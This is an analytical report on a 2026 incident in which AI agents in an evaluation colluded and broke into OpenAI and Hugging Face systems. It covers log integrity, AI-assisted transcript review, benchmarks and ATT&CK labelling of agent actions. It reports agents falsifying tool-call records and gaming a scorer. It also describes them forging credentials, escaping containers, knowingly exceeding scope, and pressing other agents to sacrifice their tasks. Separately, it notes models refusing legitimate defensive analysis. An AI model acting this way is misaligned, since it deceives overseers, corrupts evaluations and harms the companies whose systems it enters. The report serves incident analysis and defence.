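The outside copy matters most when the company that keeps the log is also under investigation. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. If OpenAI had regularly deposited hashes with an outside organization before the incident, the investigators could have checked that the company had not changed the transcripts since. A single chain covering every run would also have shown whether any runs were missing. But deposits have to be frequent, because a chain cannot protect entries that someone changes before the next one. Hashing the copy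 of the message board that OpenAI made on July 20 would not reveal changes made the day before, when agents had administrator rights over the repository.

### Why a second record is necessary

None of these protections helps if an entry is false from the start. Suppose the agent in the example reads the password file but makes the tool system report that it read the manual. The logging system receives code 21, calculates hashes of 57 and 11, and sends 11 to the outside organization. Every later check succeeds because nobody has changed anything since. The 96 transcripts have this defect, so a hash chain would have preserved their false results.

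A second record, collected independently, can expose a false transcript. For example, if an agent opens a password file but the transcript shows it opening a manual, a monitor outside the sandbox that logs which files each program opens would show the password file. The mismatch proves that at least one record is wrong, and investigators can then check which one the agent could have influenced.

Two logs kept in different places are not independent if both get their information from a tool system that the agent has compromised, because both will contain the same false result. Some agents in July also controlled the virtual machine hosting their container, so a monitor on that machine might have been vulnerable too. Network records from a separate machine would have been safer, as would the records of the organization at the other end of the connection. But a network record may show only that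 data moved, not which file it came from.

Wijk and colleagues used the message board as a second record when they traced messages to their writers. Messages that appeared after a transcript had ended exposed gaps that the transcript could not reveal. Transcripts can also reveal messages missing from the board. Agents tried to delete or edit messages, and although the investigators saw none succeed, they could not rule it out. If an agent read a message before someone deleted it, the text should survive in that agent's transcript. The writer's transcript alone is weaker evidence that the message was ever on the board, because it may have failed to post.

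A chain of thought has no comparable second record. Investigators can use Hugging Face's logs to confirm that an agent did what it wrote it would do, which makes the text more believable, but they cannot use them to confirm its reason. With access to the model, they could restart it many times from the same point, remove or change the stated reason, and see whether it still chose the same action. That would test whether the reason usually affects the model's choice, but not whether it did in the original run. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the internal research model after the incident, so even its researchers could not run this test on it.

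## Using AI models to read and label the evidence

Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, so one person working full-time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of just that length. Wijk and colleagues had six days and gave most of the reading to AI models, as did Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about the intrusion therefore depends on how well those models did the reading.

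### Models that refuse the material

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own servers. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safety filters.

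Wijk and colleagues encountered similar filters when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them access to the model without the filters, and they call this access crucial to their work. Investigators without the developer's cooperation can't count on getting it.

The problem also came up in a controlled test, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 models were asked to investigate ten hacked servers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average score, but on every attempt it refused to investigate a server infected by a self-spreading program. The older Opus 4.6 investigated the same server and got 81.5% of the detection points.

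The accuracy investigators lose by running their own model depends on which model they run. Lupinacci and colleagues found a gap of 24 percentage points between the best model they could run on two graphics cards and a leading commercial one. But in SecRespond, GLM-5.1, from the same series as Hugging Face's model, scored 76.3% on detection, close to the top score of 79.0%. A company with enough hardware may therefore lose little accuracy, at least on technical questions about what happened to a server.

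### GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst

Wijk and colleagues spent their roughly $400,000 in credits mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They ran it as "analysis agents", which often managed large teams of other agents. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The investigators mainly used what they call classifier sweeps. In each sweep, they asked Sol one question about every stretch of every transcript, such as whether the agent was trying to deceive a person. Sol listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, looked up parts of the transcripts, and wrote a report. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts.

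The human investigators mostly saw what had passed through both steps. They read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but the analysis agents had usually picked out those excerpts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not put the most important findings first. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several sweeps, including those on large joint projects and team structures.

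Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, could not reliably tell messages about falsifying transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

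A less obvious fault was that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The clearest example is the agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding title. The analysis agent's summary never plainly said that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first had *overstated* the problem. It reasoned that the agent proposing the change had approval from other agents on the message board and might also have had it from the code's owner.

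Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that Sol lied to them. Copies of Sol had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity, and reading about that might have made the Sol agents doing the analysis more likely to collude. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have. Carelessness is enough to explain the faults they did find. A summary that leaves out a deception looks the same whether the model was careless or dishonest, so investigators need to check it against the transcript.

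These faults affect some findings more than others. When an analysis agent attributes a message to a particular tool call, anyone with the transcript can check by comparing the two texts. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much more vulnerable to these faults, because a sympathetic reader would tend to reach it even if it were false. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that separate monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable, but that monitoring was unfinished.

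Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and that better instructions to the agents would have prevented some. They also say that without AI, an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available.

### Precision and recall

A model that searches records can flag something innocent or miss something it should have flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags.

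Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, and five of them read a password file. A model flags four calls, three of them correctly.

- Precision = correct flags / all flags = 3/4 = 75%
- Recall = correct flags / all real cases = 3/5 = 60%

A model can improve one score while worsening the other. If it flags all 100 calls, its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 5%.

In the OpenAI investigation, the sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits. The investigators judged three to six of them to be real, so its precision was between 30% and 60%. The false positives did little harm because people can easily read ten hits. The sweep's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many cases it missed. The sweep for falsified tool calls missed some cases, so its recall was below 100%, but nobody knows by how much.

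### What controlled tests found

Controlled tests can measure recall because the experimenters know what happened. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reconstruct whole attacks from logs. Lupinacci and colleagues built Trace2ATT&CK, which labels simulated attacks from kernel-level records. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from network logs with labels from the attackers' notes.

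| Test | Task | Best score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRespond | Investigate 10 hacked servers, with 21 ATT&CK techniques between them, and plan the cleanup | 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning | Missing traces that no alert pointed to |
| CyberClear | Reconstruct 450 attacks from logs without any hints | Out of 1: 0.89 for single steps, 0.65 for order and cause, 0.61 for details | Causal links that the logs don't support |
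| Trace2ATT&CK | Name the technique behind each of 347 simulated attacks | Correct technique among five guesses in 90.9% of tests | Confusing sub-techniques, and giving a technique the wrong ID |
| Comparison with attackers' notes | Identify attackers' tactics from network logs | Detection rates above 90% for early, externally visible phases | Missing persistence, command and control, and exfiltration |

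Some of these failures came from the records and not from the models. In the study by Hans and colleagues, security professionals attacked a simulated company network for two days and took notes on what they were doing. The monitor recorded only network traffic, which was encrypted, and not what happened inside the machines. The model that read these logs had high precision, but its recall was lower and varied more between attackers. The logs barely recorded persistence, so no analyst could have found much evidence of it there. An agent's transcript is more like the attackers' notes, so a model that has one should have better recall.

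The high precision is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures how often the model was right when it said an attacker used a given tactic at some point in the two days. If nearly every attacker used that tactic, a model that always answered yes would nearly always be right. The labels used to check its answers also came from a model, which had read the attackers' notes.

Trace2ATT&CK shows how much preparing the records matters. Each simulated attack produced about 62,000 lines of raw records on average. When Lupinacci and colleagues gave these directly to their best local model, they were too long for it in 57% of the tests, and it gave a correct technique in only 16% of all tests. They then reduced the records to a graph of which programs ran which commands and gave the model relevant ATT&CK entries. With these changes, the same model had the correct technique among its five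 guesses in 66.6% of tests. Claude Sonnet 5, the commercial model that reached 90.9%, also worked from the graphs.

The 90.9% figure overstates how often the model identified the technique on its own, because it counts a test as correct if any of five guesses is right. Each test has one correct technique, so at least four of the guesses are wrong and somebody still has to choose among them. The system also received the attacks one at a time and had the approximate time of each. Scores were lower for exact sub-techniques, at 74.8% for Sonnet 5 and 46.3% for the best local model.

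Models often recognized a technique but gave it another technique's ID. Supplying the official list of names and IDs reduced this error and raised the local models' technique scores by about six points on average.

About half of the simulated attacks failed to complete. The models identified techniques about as well in these attacks as in completed ones, but the best local model's score for exact sub-techniques fell from 60% on completed attacks to 31% on failed ones. Most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed, so investigators should be cautious about giving them very specific labels.

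In SecRespond, models missed evidence that was available to them. Wang and colleagues designed the attacks so that only 30 to 40% of the actions set off an alert, while the rest changed the disk without triggering one. Models tended to follow the alerts instead of searching the whole server. On average, they scored 75.4% on finding malicious files, programs and connections, but 58.8% on finding the mechanisms that let an intruder keep access. Opus 4.7's score of 79.0% excludes the server it refused to investigate. Counting that server as zero would lower its score to about 71%.

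A written routine from experienced responders raised Opus 4.7's score on those mechanisms from 68% to 88%, but it did not help every model on every server. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server, and Wang and colleagues think this was because the model stopped looking once it had covered the listed categories. The sweeps in the OpenAI investigation had a similar limit. For example, the sweep for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

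CyberClear's results matter most for reconstructing a sequence of events. Of its 450 cases, 318 contain a single attack step and 132 contain several. Models were much better at recognizing a step than at working out which events led to which. In one example, a Python program started a command shell, which started two other programs. A team of agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra linked Python directly to one of the two and attributed the other to that program, although the log recorded that the shell had started both. Such a mistake is hard to notice in a report because every program named is real and the sequence is plausible.

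Chen and colleagues' own system scored best on single steps, on order and cause, and on details. It reruns the supposed attack steps in an isolated environment and corrects its account if the results don't fit. This can expose an impossible step, but a step that works in the rerun may not have happened in the original attack. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the reference answers, which human experts reviewed, and GLM-5.2 alone graded the systems' answers against them, so small differences in score mean little.

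### Safeguards and how far they have evidence behind them

The malicious code change suggests that a copy of the same model is a poor reviewer, so a second model should come from another developer. Wijk and colleagues describe using only OpenAI's models. A laboratory is unlikely to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor, but it could run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines.

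SecRespond partly tests this safeguard. Three models from three developers graded every answer, and any two gave the same score on 72 to 75% of the individual points. None noticeably favored models from its own developer. But the graders had a list, written by security experts, of what a good answer should contain. Investigators of a real incident have no such list, and two models from different developers may miss the same silent trace.

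People should also check random samples by hand. To check their models' grading, Wang and colleagues drew 60 of their 280 checklist items at random and had a security expert grade ten answers on each without seeing the models' scores. For 98% of the items, the expert and the models differed by at most one point on scales of two or three points. In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators used 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI to check the timestamps, but they had no comparable check on most of their sweeps.

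The sample has to include material that the model did not flag, because checking only the flagged material measures precision but not recall. Even then, a random sample works badly for rare behavior. If 5 out of 1,200 unflagged transcripts contain an agent's attempt to warn a human, a random sample of 100 has only about a 35% chance of including any of them.

Finally, every claim in a model's report should cite the exact entry in the raw record that supports it. With such citations, a reader could have checked which program started which in the CyberClear example, or found that no evidence supported the supposed differences between two sets of transcripts. CyberClear requires systems to include evidence in their reconstructions, and SecRespond gives points for it. Neither compares the same model with and without citations, so the value of this safeguard is plausible but untested.

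Each citation should also include the entries around it, since Wijk and colleagues found single messages and fragments of reasoning hard to interpret alone. Readers can use citations to spot a charitable summary, but not to find what a model left out. For the malicious code change, a citation would have shown them the code next to the harmless-sounding title.

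## Assigning agent actions to attack techniques

An ATT&CK label is a claim about an event, so it needs a citation to the raw record. OpenAI's report ends with a list of about 70 key events, each with a time and a short description but no ATT&CK label. Most of the attack steps on the list are easy to label, but some are difficult because the agents' purpose is unclear or because the right label depends on whose systems the analyst has in mind.

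### The labeling procedure

Analysts first have to decide what counts as one event. According to the line for 08:46 on July 13 in OpenAI's list, agents ran code in the package repository, stole the key it uses to sign access tokens, and used that key to forge an administrator token. (An access token is data that a program presents instead of a password.) Giving the whole line one label would lose two of its three actions, while labeling every network request would produce thousands of labels and no overview. A workable rule is to start a new event whenever the behavior, target or immediate aim changes, and to group repetitions of the same action.

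They then describe the behavior in neutral words, such as "made an administrator token with a stolen key, and the repository accepted it". They avoid words like "backdoor" or "cover-up", which imply an aim they have not yet established.

Analysts need to identify the agent's immediate aim, because that determines the tactic. The agents' overall motive, to pass ExploitGym, is the same for nearly every event, so it doesn't distinguish them. Evidence of the immediate aim can come from the agent's reasoning or from what it did next. Half an hour after forging the token, agents used it to list the repository's users, groups and permissions. They evidently wanted a credential with administrator rights, so the tactic for the forgery is Credential Access. The names that agents choose can also help. Swarm traces found an agent that called server resources and credentials "LOOT", which is better evidence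 that it intended to take them than a log entry showing it opened a file.

Next, analysts look under that tactic for the technique that describes the behavior, which here is Forge Web Credentials (T1606). They choose a sub-technique only if the evidence is specific enough.

Finally, analysts record the source, any part of the label they inferred, whether the action succeeded, and their confidence. They should also note whether the agent had permission, because ATT&CK has no field for that. For example, an agent captured a flag at 17:34 on July 19 by exploiting its assigned target, as the evaluation required. An analyst who saw only the exploit could assign it the same technique as a forbidden exploit.

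### Twelve events from the case

In the table below, high confidence means that another analyst with the same evidence would probably choose the same label. Medium means that the technique fits but the tactic or sub-technique is debatable. Low means that another technique fits about as well, or that the label depends on a purpose nobody has established. The port sweep, the image substitution and some details of the command channel come from the main text of OpenAI's report, and the rest comes from the list in that report.

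| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Tactic | Technique | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 20:28 and 20:37 | Created two administrator accounts in OpenAI's package repository | Persistence | Create Account: Local Account (T1136.001) | High |
| June 27 | Scanned machines in OpenAI's research network for open services (a port sweep) | Discovery | Network Service Discovery (T1046) | High |
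| July 9 | Put their own container image in the repository's cache under the name of a trusted one | Persistence | Implant Internal Image (T1525) | Low |
| July 10, 09:41 | Tested Hugging Face credentials found in a public dataset and confirmed that they worked | Initial Access | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Medium |
| July 11, 16:07 | Used a flaw in Hugging Face's dataset service to run a command on a server | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | High |
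| July 11, evening | Sent commands to hijacked servers through a public dataset and collected the results there | Command and Control | Web Service: Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002) | High |
| July 11, 19:32 | Read a private key and an access token from a Hugging Face cluster's stored secrets | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials: Container API (T1552.007) | Medium |
| July 12, 22:59 | Enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's VPN (its private network for remote access) | Initial Access | External Remote Services (T1133) | Medium |
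| July 13, 00:50 | Copied private source code | Collection | Data from Information Repositories: Code Repositories (T1213.003) | High |
| July 13, 08:46 | Forged an administrator token for the package repository | Credential Access | Forge Web Credentials (T1606) | High |
| July 19, 15:59 | Broke out of a container and took over the machine running it | Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host (T1611) | High |
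| July 19, 17:11 | Deleted containers and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's cluster | Stealth, if the aim was to hide | Indicator Removal (T1070) | Low |

Analysts need to check these IDs against each new release of ATT&CK because MITRE does retire them, though rarely. In April, it merged T1562, the old technique for impairing defenses, into a new one, T1685, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. Unsecured Credentials (T1552) is in version 20. The ID for the port sweep, which appears in MITRE's *Network Service Discovery*, still had the same name in version 19.1, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research center. The other IDs date from before version 19, so analysts should check them against the current list before loading them into software.

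Two of the medium ratings come from missing detail. The Container API sub-technique applies if the agents requested the secrets from the cluster's control program, which is how they read another secret later that night. If they found the key and token in a file on a server, only the parent technique would be safe to assign. The entry for the July 10 credentials combines finding them with testing them. The discovery alone could count as Reconnaissance, since the dataset was public and the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's servers.

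The technique can also depend on where an organization stores its secrets. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud service for storing passwords and keys. ATT&CK classifies this under Credentials from Password Stores (T1555) instead of Unsecured Credentials, although the agents' aim was the same.

### One action, several labels

The VPN enrollment shows that the technique can be clear when the tactic is not. ATT&CK lists External Remote Services under both Initial Access and Persistence. Initial Access fits better here because the agents were entering a part of the network that had been closed to them, although by July 12 they had been inside Hugging Face's systems for more than a day. According to OpenAI, the VPN got them past network protections around the code repositories, and they copied source code through it less than two hours later. There is little sign that they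 were preparing to return. Still, an analyst who knew only that an unfamiliar machine had joined the VPN might reasonably choose Persistence.

The substituted container image is harder to classify. A container image is a packaged program with everything it needs to run. An agent substituted its own image for the trusted one so that the evaluation's target machine would load it, which would have let the agent run commands on the target and complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the image. Implant Internal Image describes what the agent changed, but ATT&CK lists it under Persistence, and the agent's goal was Execution. OpenAI calls the action a supply-chain attack, which suggests Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), under Initial Access. Malicious Image (T1204.003) is under Execution, but it involves a user running the image, and here an automated system would have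 run it. Each choice is defensible, so an analyst should name the alternatives.

Some labels depend on what the attack achieved. When an agent first exploited Hugging Face's dataset service, at 04:38 on July 11, it obtained internal files and credentials but did not run a command. The label could be Exploit Public-Facing Application, because the agent attacked a service on the open internet, or Exploitation for Credential Access (T1212), because it obtained credentials. By 16:07, when an agent ran a command on a server, Exploit Public-Facing Application was a much better fit.

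The right technique for an action also depends on which victim's perspective the analyst takes. Elastic, a security software company, mapped the case to ATT&CK and counted both Hugging Face and OpenAI as victims, because the agents had also broken out of OpenAI's environment. On July 9, the agents also took over a CyberGym application that belonged to neither company. This was Initial Access through a public service from the owner's perspective, but for Hugging Face it was preparation for a later attack, which ATT&CK would put under Resource Development as Compromise Infrastructure (T1584). Both labels are correct, and an analyst who merges the victims' accounts without noting whose perspective each label reflects would count one break-in as two.

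### Tidying up or removing evidence

The deletions on July 19 are the hardest row to classify because even the actor is uncertain. OpenAI's entry for 17:11 records that agent-created pods (groups of containers) and storage volumes were deleted, but not who deleted them. Responders might have done it, since they had received an alert five hours earlier. Agents are more likely, because responders only began stopping the runs at 17:37, and OpenAI explicitly names the responders in its entry for an account they deleted that night.

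If an agent did this, it may have been cleaning up things it no longer needed, or it may have wanted to hide what it had done. About half an hour earlier, agents had created a pod to read a copied disk. That attempt failed and a second pod succeeded, so there were leftovers to remove. Lupinacci and colleagues give a similar example, in which a command that empties a folder of logs could be routine maintenance or the destruction of evidence.

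The evidence left behind slightly suggests that the deletions were tidying rather than an attempt to cover tracks. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48, 23 minutes before the deletions, and it was still there when responders removed it early the next day. Responders also shut down six pods that agents had created. An agent trying to cover its tracks would have had good reason to remove the account and pods too, though it may not have known about them or may have wanted to keep its access.

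Agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to delete evidence, as Swarm traces reported, but we can infer little from that about July 19. At least some of the agents that day ran on a different model, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine those events. The transcript of the agent that issued the command could show whether it was trying to delete evidence or just tidying up. Without the transcript, it would help to know whether the agent also deleted logs, since that would be hard to explain as tidying.

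The agent's aim matters more since ATT&CK's recent changes. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE split Defense Evasion according to the attacker's intent, and that some techniques appear under both new tactics. Hiding is Stealth, while deleting logs to disrupt security is Defense Impairment. Before April, an analyst who believed the deletion was hostile could have chosen Defense Evasion without deciding which of these aims the agent had. If the agent was tidying, none of these tactics applies. The label in the table is therefore provisional, and analysts should leave it out of any count of attempts to hide.

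The same doubt applies to a label in Hugging Face's reconstruction. In noze's summary, the activity for July 13 includes "cleanup", which could describe either purpose.

### Counting failures and repeats

Analysts should label a failed attempt, and mark it as failed, if the record shows what the agent was trying to do. On Hugging Face's servers, one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol tried to read a cluster's secrets, but the system denied the request. This is attempted Credential Access, and it belongs in a list of what defenders should watch for but not in an assessment of the damage.

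How repeats are counted has a larger effect on the totals. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. Exploit Public-Facing Application counts once in a list of the techniques used in the intrusion, 41 times if counted by server, and an unknown but larger number of times if counted by attempt. Elastic lists retrying actions that had already succeeded as one sign of an agent, and attributes it to parallel workers or lost context. Such retries don't mean that the technique was more important or that the agents had trouble with it.

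Automatic activity can distort a count even more. According to OpenAI, the control program on the hijacked servers checked the public dataset for new commands every five seconds. At that rate, one server would make 17,280 checks a day, nearly as many as all the actions Hugging Face recovered from the intrusion. If analysts counted every check, Command and Control would look like the agents' main activity. They should count the channel once and record how many servers used it.

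A list of key events has the opposite problem. It leaves out most repeats, so it can show that agents used a technique but not how often. OpenAI's list includes three new administrator accounts, two on June 26 and one on July 19, but its responders removed 22 on July 20 alone.

Analysts who publish counts should therefore say whether they are counting actions, agents or machines, and should separate successes from failures. These numbers may be close together for an intrusion by one or two people, but they can differ by a factor of a thousand when hundreds of agents are at work.

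### Agreement between analysts

Two analysts can follow the same procedure and still choose different labels. The simplest way to measure their agreement is the share of events to which they gave the same label. But some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

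Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both analysts assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two analysts each label 100 events, and each uses Discovery 40 times, Credential Access 30 times, Collection 20 times and Persistence 10 times. The probability that both pick Discovery for a given event by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the corresponding products for the other three labels gives the expected chance agreement, p_e = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the analysts agree on 80 events, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71.

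Now suppose that both use Discovery 90 times and Credential Access 10 times. The expected agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they again agree on 80 events, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, slightly worse than chance. All 80 of those events are labeled Discovery, so they never agree on a case of Credential Access.

Agents can easily produce such lopsided data. If hundreds of runs repeat one obvious step, two analysts will agree on it hundreds of times, and those agreements will hide their disagreements about other steps. It is better to calculate kappa on groups of repeated actions than on every individual action.

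The analysts also need to work from the same list of events, since they can't compare labels for an event that only one of them has listed. Kappa in this form allows one label per event, so they have to choose a main label for each event or calculate kappa separately for each technique. They should report agreement on tactics, techniques and sub-techniques separately, because two analysts who both choose Unsecured Credentials for the cluster's secrets, but different sub-techniques, disagree much less than two who choose different tactics.

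The tests of Trace2ATT&CK instead measured how often a model's guesses included the technique that researchers had deliberately simulated. In a real incident, nobody has a list of the correct techniques, so agreement between analysts is one of the few checks available. For the Hugging Face case, Elastic's mapping allows a rough comparison. It lists six tactics: Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, and Command and Control. The twelve events above involve seven tactics if the doubtful deletion is left out.

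| | Elastic names the tactic | Elastic does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic is in the twelve events | 4 | 3 |
| Tactic is not in the twelve events | 2 | 6 |

The two mappings agree on 10 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics, or 67%. The agreement expected by chance is (7/15 × 6/15) + (8/15 × 9/15) = 0.51, so kappa is only 0.32.

Much of the difference comes from scope and purpose rather than judgment. Elastic worked from public disclosures about the whole intrusion and wanted to match it to its own detection rules, while the twelve events are a selection that includes attacks on OpenAI. Elastic also left Discovery off its list of tactics, although it lists Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) among the techniques. Adding Discovery would raise kappa to 0.46. Kappa is too sensitive to a single tactic here to show how reliable ATT&CK labels are. A proper test would have several analysts separately label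 the same few hundred events using the same evidence.

The mappings also differ on the technique for the command channel. Elastic chose Application Layer Protocol (T1071), which covers commands hidden in ordinary network traffic. Web Service is more specific because the agents used an existing public site. Both labels are accurate, but software that compares them by ID would treat them as unrelated.

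### What the labels add for defenders

Seven of the twelve events fit ATT&CK well, three fit with some doubt about the details, and two depend on a debatable choice. That is a good result for a catalog of human intruders' behavior, but the events are mostly recognizable attack steps, not a random sample. OpenAI's list also includes messages between agents and interference with the evaluation, for which ATT&CK has few suitable labels.

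Defenders can use an attack step's label to find out which records to check. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Network Service Discovery Across Platforms* (2025) describes how to detect a port sweep by combining records of newly started programs with records of their connections, then looking for a program that contacts many addresses in sequence. Each organization sets the number of destinations that triggers an alert and can list known scanning programs. The list would help little against agents that write their own scanners, as these did, but the pattern of connections would still be visible.

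But a shared label doesn't guarantee that a defense works. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarizes a study of 144 detection rules that use Windows security logs. The study found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show how deep or good the detection is. A rule may catch one way of using a technique and miss others. Elastic, which has a commercial interest in its rules, says it does not claim to cover every variant the agents tried. It recommends watching for outcomes, such as a data-processing program starting a command shell or credentials suddenly being used from a new place. It also advises leaving those alerts on when an approved agent triggers them.

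OpenAI detected the port sweep on June 27 but let the run continue. Labeling the sweep Network Service Discovery would hardly have changed the on-call staff's decision, since administrators scan networks too. Knowing about the two administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before might have changed it. An unauthorized account followed by a scan looks much more like an intrusion than either does alone, but responders did not find evidence of an unauthorized account until July 5.

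## Behavior outside the attack taxonomy, and taxonomies made for agents

ATT&CK covers the break-ins of July 2026 fairly well, but much of what the agents did that week was not a break-in. Wijk and colleagues believe that, from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the message board went into joint projects to fool the evaluation. ATT&CK has labels for some steps in these projects, such as escaping from a container, but not for the projects themselves.

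### What the labels leave out

The clearest omission from the attack taxonomy is cheating on a test. The agents already had correct flags but wanted to make them look legitimately captured, so in one project they tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions. They built easier versions of many programs, but Wijk and colleagues never saw them get the evaluation to use one. An analyst can label the substitution, as with the container image of July 9, but a spy who planted the image to steal data would get the same label.

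Other agents studied the scorer. It ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could observe it without help. Agents left scripts behind to report to the board, and one script eventually reported the first part of the command that started the scorer. The board held 351 messages connected with such scripts. The nearest ATT&CK tactic is Discovery, but its techniques cover things like accounts, files and networks, not how a test is scored.

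These experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the organizers needed volunteers. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into taking the risk. KAM1196A promised to take down its own target program, which it could not restore, and then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result "saves hundreds". KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though the investigators did not confirm that it went ahead. In an earlier experiment, agent 53927 tried to force a reset of its container and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the attempt. ATT&CK's Impact tactic could describe the damage to the container, but not one agent persuading another to give up its own task.

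ATT&CK also has no way to record that an agent knew it was exceeding its instructions. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. Some seem to have followed the board's limits instead of the evaluation's. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that no other agent had put a hold on them, and apparently concluded that it was free to try them. Another agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. That refusal is important evidence about the model, but it produced no attack step to label.

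### An authorized user and a damaged test

ATT&CK has these omissions because it focuses on outside adversaries, whose first unauthorized access gives analysts something to look for. The agents started inside, as authorized users. According to OpenAI, they built the first message board in May with the login it had given them for installing software, without exploiting any flaw. The main board in July also required only the permissions that agents needed to install packages.

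In an example OpenAI gives from training, an agent had to re-create a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the library into its answer and earned a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. ATT&CK could label the use of the flaw, but the harm was that the score no longer measured the agent's ability and that training had reinforced the cheating. No data left the company and no service failed.

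In most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training, agents got answers from public websites or the code's version history, which involved no flaw. ATT&CK has a technique for searching public websites, but it describes intruders gathering information about a victim, and these cases had no victim.

The falsified tool calls are harder to classify. Neither Stealth nor Defense Impairment fits them well, because the agents falsified them to deceive a scorer, not a defender. But if a security monitor reads the same transcripts, the false entries weaken a defense even if the agents didn't intend that. An analyst would leave the event unlabeled if classifying by aim, but would choose Defense Impairment if classifying by effect.

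OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents' behavior does "not always fit neatly" into existing categories of safety or security incidents. It now plans to include specialists from both fields in its response to such cases.

### Attacks that agents run by themselves

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic found another gap in ATT&CK, this time in its coverage of attacks that people direct. They matched all 13,873 malicious actions in their data to ATT&CK, but found no ID for an agent running a whole attack, changing course in real time, or carrying out steps without human involvement. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques under 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of actors they rated as medium risk.

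The complete match is less impressive than it sounds, because the accounts were selected for having enough detail to map. ATT&CK does lack an ID for an agent deciding what to do next, but this is not quite a missing technique, since ATT&CK has no ID for a human intruder's decisions either. It records the steps an intruder took, not who chose them. Autonomy describes the actor or the whole intrusion, so attaching it to a single event, such as the theft of a password, would be awkward.

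The finding may also be partly out of date, because Guru and colleagues used version 18, and MITRE added what it calls AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in October, in version 20. Labeling an action as the use of AI in an attack would still not show whether the agent had permission to take it.

### ATLAS and OWASP's list

MITRE's catalog for AI, ATLAS, is organized like ATT&CK around techniques that adversaries use. It is based on case studies, but its standard of evidence is looser than ATT&CK's because it can include techniques that no one has yet used in a real attack. MITRE grades each technique by maturity, and the grade "feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

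Published counts of ATLAS's contents conflict, mostly because it grows so fast. MITRE gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, from the fall of 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security company's guide that cites MITRE's changelog, gives 16, 84 and 56 for version 5.1.0, from that November. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a phase of work that had just ended, but gave no new total. Some of those may already be in the November figures, so adding them could count them twice. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a count is of little use without a version number.

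Many of the additions to ATLAS treat agents as something for adversaries to exploit. Cunningham and Dotter write that agents' independence creates new opportunities for adversaries. This approach fits cases in which an outsider hijacks an agent. In the July case, nobody attacked OpenAI's agents, so the only adversaries to describe with ATLAS are the agents themselves.

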